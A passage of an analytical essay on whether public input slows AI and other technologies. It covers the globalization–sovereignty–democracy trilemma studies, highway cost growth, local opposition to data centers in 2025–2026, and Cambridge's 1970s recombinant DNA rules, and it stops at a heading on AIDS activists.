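In *The Political-Economy Trilemma*, Aizenman and Ito (2020) scored 139 countries on globalization, sovereignty and democracy from 1975 to 2016. Each score is a weighted average of several measures, with weights chosen to capture as much of their common variation as possible. Aizenman and Ito capped extreme values and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

- Globalization combines openness to trade and finance with political ties, such as treaties and embassies, and personal ones, such as phone calls, tourism and migration.
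- Democracy combines a standard rating of a country's democratic and autocratic institutions with an index of how hard it is for one leader to change policy.
- Sovereignty combines three facts about the government: how far power is concentrated in few parties, whether nationalists run the executive, and whether the government controls both houses of the legislature.

They then ran the constant-sum regression from their monetary work and again got a fit above 90%, but such a regression would fit that well with or without a tradeoff. They put more emphasis on the weights. In developing countries all three weights were positive, which they interpreted as a trilemma. In rich countries democracy hardly changed, so they dropped it from the equation. The weights on globalization and sovereignty were then both positive, and they concluded that rich countries had faced a dilemma between the two.

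These are the average scores in the first and last periods they compare:

| Countries and years | Globalization | Democracy | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialized, 1975–81 | 0.518 | 0.914 | 0.405 |
| Industrialized, 2009–16 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.288 |
| Emerging markets, 1975–81 | 0.196 | 0.457 | 0.654 |
| Emerging markets, 2009–16 | 0.522 | 0.678 | 0.455 |
| Other developing, 1975–81 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.703 |
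| Other developing, 2009–16 | 0.476 | 0.558 | 0.509 |

In all three groups globalization rose and sovereignty fell, as Rodrik's argument would suggest, but the regression greatly overstates the tradeoff for the rich countries. With democracy left out, the weights are 1.04 on globalization and 0.47 on sovereignty, so each 0.1 gain in globalization should reduce sovereignty by about 0.22. The rich countries gained 0.427 in globalization, which implies a 0.94 fall in sovereignty, more than twice its starting level, but their sovereignty fell by only 0.117.

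When the equation includes democracy, the weight on globalization is 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the same 0.1 gain in globalization implies a loss of less than 0.02 in sovereignty. The estimated tradeoff therefore depends almost entirely on whether the equation includes the democracy score, which barely changes.

The weighted sum that is supposed to stay at 1 also drifts. In the version without democracy, the sum calculated from rich countries' averages rises from about 0.73 in the first period to 1.12 in the last. Aizenman and Ito report this drift, with predictions below 1 until about 2000 and above 1 afterwards. Rich countries could not have spent more than a decade above 1 if that were the most a country could have.

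### What the sovereignty score measures

Aizenman and Ito's sovereignty score mostly describes party politics. They reason, perhaps correctly, that a fragmented government will find it harder to push policies that benefit only its own country. Ito's plain-language account of the research, *Global politics from the view of the political-economy trilemma*, gives Brexit as an example of a country reclaiming its sovereignty, but leaving the European Union doesn't by itself change any of the score's three components. Aizenman and Ito also attribute the fall in rich countries' sovereignty mainly to the building of the European Union, which the score doesn't record either.

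In developing countries, part of the tradeoff may come from how democracy and sovereignty are measured. A government that controls both houses can change policy easily, which raises its sovereignty score and lowers its democracy score. When a one-party state holds its first competitive election and a coalition takes office, its democracy score rises and its sovereignty score falls, even if no foreign government or investor has gained influence. The sharpest break in these countries' scores on both measures came in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Many formerly communist countries also enter the data only in the 1990s, so changes in the averages partly reflect which countries are included.

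The democracy score doesn't fit Rodrik's argument very well either. A country in the golden straitjacket keeps its elections, so it could keep a perfect rating for its institutions even though it can no longer respond to voters on economic policy. The second component also counts difficulty in changing policy as a sign of democracy, whereas Rodrik worries that voters can't get policy changed.

### A good that does not vary

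Better measures wouldn't solve a more basic problem, which is that rich countries' average democracy score varied too little to show how much democracy matters to the tradeoff. It stayed between 0.914 and 0.945 in all five periods. Aizenman and Ito describe it as above 0.95 throughout, slightly higher than their own averages, but it was nearly flat either way.

The reported dilemma between globalization and sovereignty is what a real three-way tradeoff would look like if no rich country ever changed how democratic it was. With democracy fixed, more of one would mean less of the other. But the data would look the same if democracy required giving up neither. The scores therefore cannot show what a rich country would lose by giving its voters more say, or gain by giving them less.

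If rich countries' democracy scores now move apart, newer data may let a later study estimate what Aizenman and Ito could not. Aizenman and Ito call their own index "rather coarse" and point out that the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm, has rated the United States a "flawed democracy" since 2016. The EIU again warns of democratic backsliding there in its latest index, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026).

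### Tests with other measures

Funke and Zhong (2020), in *The political globalisation trilemma revisited*, used a more sensitive democracy index, based on surveys of experts, for 165 countries from 2006 to 2017. They measured globalization by rules on trade and investment. They measured sovereignty by inverting an index of treaties and memberships in international organizations, so a country that signs more treaties counts as less sovereign, whereas in Aizenman and Ito's data it counts as more globalized. Funke and Zhong's measure is closer to what Rodrik meant, but it also has an overlap, because a trade agreement can both raise a country's globalization score and lower its sovereignty score.

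Funke and Zhong removed 13 outlying countries and estimated the long-run relationship of sovereignty with globalization and democracy. On scales from 1 to 10, one more point of globalization was associated with 0.18 points less sovereignty, and one more point of democracy with 0.13 points less. They conclude that this confirms the trilemma, and attribute their disagreement with Aizenman and Ito about democracy mainly to their use of a better index.

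I would call the tradeoff shallow if it exists.

A country that went from the lowest to the highest score on both globalization and democracy would lose less than three of nine possible points of sovereignty. Under a strict trilemma, it would lose nearly all of them. The estimates assume that the long-run tradeoff is the same in every country. Two other methods gave estimates with the same signs, but neither result was statistically significant. A formal comparison favored the first method because its results didn't differ significantly from the others, but with twelve years of data per country, imprecise estimates would rarely differ significantly anyway.

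In Funke and Zhong's data for 2017, however, more globalized countries were also more democratic than others with similar sovereignty, whereas a trilemma implies they should be less so. Wealth may explain this, since rich countries tend to be both open and democratic. Funke and Zhong also single out Switzerland, which seems to contradict the trilemma by combining direct democracy, an open economy and fiercely guarded sovereignty.

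In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Stefani Branilović and Tibor Rutar likewise report that globalization and democracy rose together in more than 140 countries between 1980 and 2022, though they found no correlation for 2011 to 2022 alone. They describe these results as associations rather than causes. Their comparison also leaves out sovereignty, and countries that became more globalized and more democratic by handing powers to international bodies would fit Rodrik's theory.

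Other critics doubt that the tradeoff involves exactly three goods. *National policy space* distinguishes formal from effective sovereignty, and the process of democracy from its content. It concludes that countries face tradeoffs at a series of margins rather than a trilemma.

Rodrik proposed another trilemma in a 2024 column, *A New Trilemma Haunts the World Economy*. He worried that it might be impossible to fight climate change, support the middle class in rich countries and reduce global poverty all at once, and he tied the conflict to "current policy trajectories". But in *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025), he argued that countries can achieve all three.

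His reasons, set out in Planetary Choices' *Beyond Trade-offs* (2026), concern particular pairs of goals. Protecting factory jobs in rich countries hurts poor exporters, but most future jobs will be in services, which need much less protection from trade. Cutting emissions seemed to require sacrificing growth, until China made solar and wind power cheap by treating them as a growth industry. The economist Marcel Fratzscher answered that countries still have a reason to hold back on climate policy when others do. But this kind of argument can at least be checked one pair at a time.

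### What a comparable test for AI would need

Testing the AI claim would require separate measures of public input, progress and safety, so that no single event changes two of them by definition. Existing indexes only partly provide these. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces an index that scores AI producers on participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability, but only participatory governance comes close to public input. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) compares AI policies in 80 countries, though a written policy may change very little in practice. The Global Center on AI Governance has gathered more than 100,000 data points for its own country index.

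Safety is harder to measure. Catastrophes are too rare to count. Stanford HAI (2026) includes AI incidents in its annual review of the field, but incident counts rise with use and with willingness to report. A company under close public scrutiny could look less safe because it discloses more.

The test would also need real variation in public input, and there has been very little among leading AI companies. Several have consulted the public about how their models should behave, but only in an advisory way. Executives, boards and investors decide what to train and when to release it, and none of the companies has given the public a binding vote on either. A company that expects public input to slow it down has little reason to be the first to offer one. Laws passed by elected governments constrain the companies, but usually all of them at once, so they don't create differences between them.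 In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a 2026 submission to the United Nations, Davies was still asking for a commitment to build public participation into AI governance.

If someone scored these companies from 0 to 1 on public input, most would sit close to 0, much as rich countries sit close to 1 on democracy. The cost of this can be worked out. When a researcher estimates the effect of public input on delay by comparing companies, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is

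σ/(s√n)

where σ is the spread in delays from other causes, s is the spread in public input, and n is the number of companies. Suppose there are eight companies, and other causes make their release dates vary by about three months. If public input varies by only 0.05, the standard error is 21 months, and even if full public input really delayed releases by three years, the study could not reliably tell that from no delay. If public input varied by 0.3, the standard error would fall to about three and a half months.

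Comparing countries would give a larger sample, but few countries develop leading models, and the rest mostly use their models. A country could hold a citizens' assembly on AI every year without changing how fast the models its people use improve. Countries' formal commitments are also becoming more similar. CAIDP (2026) counts 45 countries that have signed or ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

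Finally, the variation must not be caused by the outcomes. A company might consult the public because it has had an accident, which would make public input look dangerous, or because it is far ahead and has time to spare, which would make public input look fast. Shambaugh's interest rate test largely avoided this problem, because the American central bank doesn't set its rate to suit a small country with a dollar peg. The equivalent for AI would be a company that sent randomly chosen decisions to a public panel, or a law that required panels only for models above a certain size, so that researchers could compare models just above and below the threshold. Residents' say over construction projects has varied far more, both between places and over the decades, than the public's say inside AI companies, and researchers have measured its effect on speed and cost.

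## How public input slows construction, from highways to data centers

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center, a building full of servers that train and run AI models, on farmland at the edge of a town. The town publishes a notice of the application, waits thirty days, and then holds hearings where neighbors complain about noise, water and electricity bills. The developer may have to redesign the site, which means new drawings, new permits and sometimes another hearing. If the town approves the project, opponents can sue, and a judge can make the town repeat a step it did badly. At almost any point the council can refuse permission, and in some places voters can reject the project in a referendum.

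Only notices, hearings and lawsuits mainly cause delay, though people tend to use that word for redesigns and refusals too. A redesign also costs money. The developer has to pay for an added sound wall, for example, even if the building opens on schedule. A refusal ends the project on that site, though the developer may build it somewhere else.

Hearings can take a long time without postponing anything. If A is the time needed to win permission, B the time to build, P the wait for electricity and C the wait for chips, then

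time until opening = the largest of (A + B), P and C

If a data center needs 12 months for permission and then 18 for construction, and meanwhile electricity takes 48 months and chips take 12, it opens after 48 months. Hearings could go on for another 18 months without delaying the opening. If the developer instead brings in gas generators that can run after 24 months, the data center can open after 30 months. Permission is then the binding constraint, even though the hearings haven't changed, because every extra month of hearings postpones the opening by a month.

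### Why interstate highways tripled in cost

*Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2023) measured how the cost of American highways changed as citizens gained more ways to object to them. The Interstate Highway System suits this kind of study because planners had settled most of the routes by the mid-1950s, the federal government paid 90% of the cost, and a mile built in 1985 had to serve much the same purpose as one built in 1960.

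For each state, Brooks and Liscow divided spending on new construction by the number of miles opened. Because states spend money before a road opens, the two researchers matched each mile to three years of spending, with 45% from the year it opened, 38% from the year before and 17% from the year before that. In 2016 dollars, a mile cost about $8.5 million between 1958 and 1963. By the mid-1980s it cost about $16 million more, or roughly three times as much.

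The increase in spending per mile barely changed when Brooks and Liscow allowed for steep ground, water, population density and which states were building, which suggests that states hadn't simply left the hardest miles until last. The prices of labor and materials hardly rose faster than inflation, so states must have been putting more labor and material into each mile. Some of the extra work is visible in the roads. States built almost no noise walls before the early 1970s and steadily more after 1974. From 1970 on, the share of miles with an elevated highway was 28% higher than before, and routes were 17% more winding.

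Costs began to climb around 1970, when Americans were gaining new ways to challenge their government. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 let individuals sue agencies that didn't follow it faithfully, and changes in legal doctrine and new social movements gave citizens more influence. Brooks and Liscow call this combination "citizen voice". In the 2021 version of their paper, growth in land-use lawsuits statistically accounts for about a quarter of the increase in cost, and rising incomes and house prices account for just over half.

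These two shares may overlap, so they shouldn't be added to explain three quarters of the increase. Incomes and lawsuits rose over the same years, so a regression may attribute part of one's effect to the other. They may also be parts of the same process. Brooks and Liscow found no statistically significant link between income and highway costs before 1970, and a link five times stronger from 1970 on. Perhaps wealthier residents had long wanted quieter and less intrusive roads, but only then gained the power to make states build them. If so, public input also caused part of the half associated with incomes and house prices.

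Brooks and Liscow rightly call their evidence on citizen voice "suggestive". The new federal law covered the whole country at once, so researchers have no states without it for comparison. Other changes around 1970 could also have contributed, and Brooks and Liscow couldn't rule out that many small changes in federal standards added up to a large one. Causation could also run the other way if expensive, intrusive highways attracted more lawsuits.

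The study measures dollars rather than time, but higher costs also slowed interstate construction. Brooks and Liscow (2021) explain in *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?* that gas-tax revenue capped what states could spend in any one year, so a higher cost per mile meant fewer miles built each year. A state with $100 million a year could finish almost twelve miles at $8.5 million each, but only four at $25 million. In 1956, officials expected to complete the system in about thirteen years, but it took more than forty.

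Some of the extra money may have bought better roads. A noise wall benefits the people living behind it, but the cost per mile doesn't include that benefit. Brooks and Liscow found that states that had spent more per mile had fewer deaths on their interstates, possibly because the roads were safer.

Brooks and Liscow also found that costs varied widely between states. Delaware spent just over $50 million a mile and North Dakota about $3 million. If every state above the median had spent only the median amount, the whole system would have cost 40% less. Terrain and population explain part of the gap. The right to sue under federal law can't explain it directly, because people in every state had that right, though they may have used it very differently. Of the kinds of spending Brooks and Liscow examined, Medicare spending per patient correlated most closely with highway spending, and they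 suggest that litigious citizens could be driving up both.

### Procedures that took less time than critics expected

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. Legal scholars had argued that such procedures "ossified" rulemaking, making it so slow that agencies would give up on it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using regulations that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They found mixed and fairly weak evidence for ossification. As procedures accumulated, the department continued to issue many rules, fairly quickly.

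Cary Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) examines negotiated rulemaking, a more intensive kind of input in which an agency brings the affected groups together to draft a rule before publishing it. Supporters had hoped this would save time and prevent lawsuits. At the Environmental Protection Agency, negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for other rules, and they drew lawsuits at least as often. Negotiation therefore disappointed its supporters, but it also didn't cause long delays, even though it brought opposing interest groups together.

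Neither result applies directly to a fight about a building. The agency chose which rules to negotiate, presumably avoiding hopeless cases. A study of finished rules also misses any that officials abandoned or never attempted. Most commenters on federal rules are organized groups that expect some rule to pass, whereas neighbors often want no data center at all.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5. The rules at the time required at least 45 days for public comments on a draft, which is less than 4% of the median. Agencies spent most of the remaining time on studies, coordination and revisions. Some of that work was probably a response to the public, because agencies that expect lawsuits write longer, more careful documents. In 2023 Congress set a two-year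 limit for these statements, which shortens the process without necessarily reducing the public's say.

### Counting the data centers that residents stopped

AI companies need data centers to improve and sell their models, so opposition to these buildings is the most direct evidence that public input slows AI. The publication Heatmap counted two American projects cancelled over local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

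Two other organizations keep their own counts. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, includes projects that opponents delayed as well as those they blocked. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, publishes a count of cancellations.

| Compiler | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 GW |
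| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Fortune (2026). The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

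The rows can't be added up because a project that residents delayed in February and blocked in May could appear in two of them. The dollar values are mostly what developers announced, which may be far more than they would have spent. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives a total of $271 million for all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024, presumably a misprint for $271 billion. Relae's total is more than double the seven cancellations it counted a year earlier, but this doesn't show that cancellations sped up during 2026. Fortune reported more than 20 in the first three months of the year, and Data Center Watch's count fell between the first quarter and the second.

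Local governments caused most of these cancellations. McLaren reported that they formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The withdrawals are the hardest to interpret, because a developer who can't find a customer or a grid connection may also pull out and cite local opposition to save face.

Opposition doesn't always work, either. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune.

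### Local votes and state moratoria

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses among the measures that passed. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry. Including six earlier votes, limits won 46 of 47 votes in 2026.

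These results show that, where residents had a vote, they wanted most of the slowdown, rather than it being time lost in consulting them. The results don't represent national opinion on AI, because measures reach the ballot mostly in places where people are already upset, and 21 of the 40 results in favor of limits came from Ohio. Nine of the 40 were on non-binding questions.

A town's vote on a data center also affects people who can't vote in it. Neighbors bear the noise and the strain on the water supply, while the people who would use the extra computing power mostly live elsewhere. A town may lose little by refusing a data center, but if every town refuses, AI becomes slower and more expensive for everyone, including people in those towns. Local votes could therefore slow AI more than the country as a whole would choose. Overriding those votes, however, lets the rest of the country put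 the burden on a few towns without asking them.

By June 2026, local governments had passed more than 300 data center bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Some places are using the pauses to write rules. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until June 30, 2027, and officials said they needed more time to assess possible regulations (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

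New York became the first state to pause new data centers on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The moratorium covers new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts and lasts up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) and Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Data Center Watch reports that large projects seeking grid connections in the state total more than 12 gigawatts, though not all are data centers. The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

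Maine's legislature had approved an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 MW earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers declined to exempt a project in the town of Jay. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) dismisses the Maine bill because the state had less than 5 MW planned. That seems inconsistent with the reason for the veto, since a project under 20 MW wouldn't have needed an exemption. The paper probably left out the Jay project because the project was at an early stage.

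### What share of capacity is at stake

The share of planned capacity that residents have stopped depends mostly on what counts as planned. Gizmodo compared the 4.7 GW cancelled in 2025 with the 106 GW that analysts expect American data centers to need by 2035, which gives about 4%, but that total will take many years to build and the cancellations cover only one. Developers have also asked American utilities to connect more than 1,000 GW, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The 2025 cancellations are less than half a percent of those requests, but nobody expects developers to build most of what they have requested.

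TechSpot reports a much higher figure. In the second quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed projects amounting to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. This figure may instead overstate how often opposition blocks or delays projects, because an organization that tracks opposition is likely to notice a project when residents start fighting it.

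Heatmap's 25 projects averaged about 190 MW each. If Relae's 16 were the same size, residents stopped about 3 GW in one quarter in late 2026, or roughly 12 GW a year at that pace. That is nearly a third of the 38 GW expected to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most cancelled projects were years from opening and many would have failed anyway, so the cancellations wouldn't necessarily reduce the capacity added in 2027 by a third.

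For the next year or two, the better figure is the share of advanced projects that residents are holding up. Tom's Hardware reports that the 300-plus bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined 2.3 GW, or about 6% of the 38 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis check building sites with satellite images. Over six months, they changed their forecasts for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for the large technology companies' own data centers and by less than 5% for rented space, and those changes cover every cause of delay. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and gains from discrediting free ones, and it published these numbers in June, before New York's moratorium. Even so, the two sources roughly agree, and public opposition is probably delaying a few percent of the capacity due in 2026 and 2027.

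A ban in a county with no data centers delays nothing today, but it could slow construction later because it can stop developers from ever proposing one. Counts of cancellations won't include those missing projects. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments acting before anyone has proposed a specific project.

### Cancelled projects and projects that moved

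AI companies lose much less when a project moves than when it is canceled. If a 200 MW data center opens nine months late in another county, the company loses 150 megawatt-years of computing, plus whatever it spent on the first site. If the company cancels the project, it loses 200 megawatt-years for each year the building would have run.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say large developers plan for refusals by holding land in several places. When a developer expects to lose a vote, it often withdraws the application, partly because a public defeat would encourage opponents in other counties. It then moves to a friendlier area, files a modified design, or looks for land outside city limits where it needs fewer approvals. Most of the projects that opponents stopped had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid, so they weren't close to opening.

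The headline counts don't separate canceled projects from ones that moved, so they don't show how much capacity the country lost. The locations of bans and new data centers are consistent with some projects having moved. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones. But land is also cheaper in rural areas, so many of those data centers might have gone there without the bans.

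Relocation also works less well as restrictions spread. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that moratoria were overwhelmingly in places that didn't matter to the industry, such as four Indiana counties with no data centers. That was less true by September, because the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, the heart of the world's largest data center market, had voted to pause new applications, the trade publication DCD reported. Developers who leave Loudoun County can easily find other land, but land with fast electricity and network connections is much scarcer.

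### Whether power would have held the projects up anyway

In some American metropolitan areas, a new grid connection takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical construction times of 12 to 18 months. A developer facing a seven-year wait for the grid could spend five and a half years on hearings without opening any later. In those places public input adds almost no delay to AI, provided the town doesn't refuse and the developer can seek permission and power at the same time.

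Many data centers are late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus in New Jersey whose developer promised the first 50 MW in four months but took ten or eleven, mainly because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical equipment took longer to install than expected. A campus in Denton, Texas, missed its dates because of permitting problems, bad weather and a redesign to fit a change in Nvidia's chips. Some electrical equipment is also very scarce, and several large manufacturers are fully booked on their main products for the next three to four years. When chips or transformers are scarcer than sites, a company that loses one site can install them at another, and the country's total capacity hardly changes.

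These bottlenecks are also part of a dispute over how much data center capacity is late. Axios reported in February that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be delayed, citing the research firm Sightline Climate, and named power, grid equipment and opposition as causes. A related claim, that only 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States was under construction, spread widely. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two largest technology companies alone were building more than 5 GW, and that most of the supposedly late projects had never had a realistic 2026 date. If they are right, neither public opposition nor power shortages explain most of the missing capacity.

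Demand for data centers is real. Innis (2026), in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies*, reported in February that project delays had caused construction in major North American markets to fall for the first time since 2020. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that by August construction had reached a record, though only 1.4% of space was vacant, and that developers were counting local approvals as an obstacle alongside power and fiber. Opposition grew throughout those months but did not stop construction from recovering. Still, with so little vacant space, any project that opponents delay will keep a customer waiting.

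Power supply and public opposition are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. Developers increasingly avoid the grid by building their own gas plants, which shortens the wait for electricity and leaves less spare time in the schedule for hearings. But TechSpot points out that gas plants and new transmission lines give residents more to object to. A shortage of grid power can therefore lead neighbors to fight a project they might have tolerated, and make that fight more costly for the developer.

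Both happened at a campus that STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the project through government filings. The campus was to run on two sets of gas turbines. The developer had requested a limit for each set just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply, but state officials calculated that one set could emit 521 tons and the other 388. After about 7,155 public comments, and with the developer planning to change its application, the state ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April 22 to July 21, 2026. In late April Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells that it expected to emit about 37 tons.

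The postponed decision nominally delayed the project by three months, and the redesign cut the planned pollution by more than 90%. But the fuel cells still needed gas, which required a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and federal regulators opened a full review because the developer missed a deadline for clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Oracle had told investors that customers would get the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. By their account, organized opponents slowed every stage. Without gas, though, the campus couldn't have opened on time even if the state had skipped the hearing.

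## How public input can speed a technology up

Public input can also save time. When a town debates a technology once and then writes rules, later developers can plan around them. Patients, workers and neighbors may know things that developers don't. People who had a say early may also be less likely to oppose a project after a company has invested in it.

The evidence for these three ideas is uneven. Researchers have tested whether outsiders' knowledge helps, using randomized studies and a German law that divided companies by founding date. The evidence on early rules and backlash comes only from histories of particular places, so nobody can check what would have happened there without public input.

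### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to take genes from one organism and copy them in another, usually a bacterium. Some of them worried that the technique, called recombinant DNA, might create a dangerous germ. In February 1975 about 150 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on the terms for resuming their experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based largely on those discussions. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4.

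Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local paper, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). The notice mentioned renovations but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Then another paper ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed picking fights with the university, held his own hearings.

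That summer the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium and later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Scheffler describes a ban on all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's 1976 *Current Opinion* reports that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The 1976 account is probably right, since it is more specific and was written at the time.

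The council also appointed nine residents to a review board. None was a research scientist, though several worked in public health. In January 1977 the board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson they were impressed with the board's work.

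The council turned the recommendations into a city ordinance in February, about seven months after the moratorium began. The ordinance banned P4 research, made the NIH guidelines compulsory and created a city committee to supervise the universities' safety committees. The university committees had to include laboratory technicians, and people doing the research needed safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine.

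The restrictions did slow some scientists down. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, complained that Cambridge forbade experiments the NIH allowed. The chemist Walter Gilbert took important cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared that the city's rules would delay them. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere, partly because of the moratorium and partly because Harvard hadn't finished building its P3 laboratory.

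### Why biotechnology firms chose Cambridge

Cambridge's biosafety ordinance may have helped the companies that came later. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment and "anchored the industry" in the city. They call their paper an interpretative history, and it doesn't compare Cambridge with a similar city that had no ordinance.

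Scheffler has more direct evidence from the internal papers of Biogen, an early biotechnology company that was looking for an American site in 1980. Its scientific advisers wanted to be near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. One of its investors warned that the city's biohazard committee would limit the company's work. Biogen's finance chief conceded that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere, but wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while nearby towns remained uncertain.

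Biogen even helped restore the rules. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed them, and the company's letter of inquiry exposed the mistake. In April 1981 the council passed a revised version that covered private firms and made them share the cost of enforcement, as The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported.

A company could reasonably prefer strict rules to none. Suppose permits in Cambridge always take six months, while a company in an unregulated town has a three-in-four chance of facing no objections and a one-in-four chance of a two-year fight. The average delay is six months in both places, but a young company that can survive only one year of waiting has a one-in-four chance of going bankrupt in the unregulated town.

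Genetics Institute, another company started by a Harvard scientist, had this kind of bad luck. In late 1980 it planned a laboratory in Somerville, which borders Cambridge but had no recombinant DNA rules. Two hundred residents came to a meeting, the city's aldermen refused a permit and seemed ready to ban the work altogether, and the company gave up on the site. It then tried Boston, where hundreds of people turned out and the city wrote its own ordinance. The company opened a laboratory in Boston but couldn't expand into manufacturing there, and it moved to Cambridge in 1982. When Biogen applied that spring to build a pilot plant in Cambridge, no residents came to object.

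Banks also treated public opposition as a financial risk. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and were hard to convert to other uses, and the investors who paid for research didn't want to pay for buildings. Biotechnology companies therefore needed construction loans, often before they had any profits. Some lenders asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process.

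### Would the firms have come anyway?

California is the best reason to doubt that the ordinance mattered much. Biotechnology companies there grew quickly while avoiding local rules. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco because it feared that other towns would regulate it, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next door to Berkeley, for similar reasons. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's faster start in California to looser regulation. Both regions had outstanding universities but only one had strict rules, so strict rules can't have been necessary for the industry to grow quickly.

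Comparing towns within greater Boston is more informative, because the sites in Somerville and Boston were also close to Harvard's laboratories. The universities probably explain why these companies came to the area, and the ordinance helps explain why they settled in Cambridge rather than Somerville or Boston. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about Scheffler's research, also mentions local talent as a reason the firms came.

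When a company moves from Somerville to Cambridge, biotechnology gains only the time the company would have lost fighting local opposition in a town without rules. The move itself adds nothing, just as a data center that moves to the next county isn't a net gain. That time was at risk only because residents were already alarmed and their governments could refuse permission. If nobody had worried about recombinant DNA, the seven-month moratorium would have been a net loss of time.

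The companies also wanted less public input once the rules existed. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it objected to annual permit reviews because they would let the city shut a plant that had cost millions. It got an annual inspection instead. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, later offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's that gave the power of approval to boards of health rather than public hearings. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had their own rules. A town that pauses data center development to write rules could help developers in the same way, but only if it does not keep changing them afterward.

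### AIDS activists and faster drug approval

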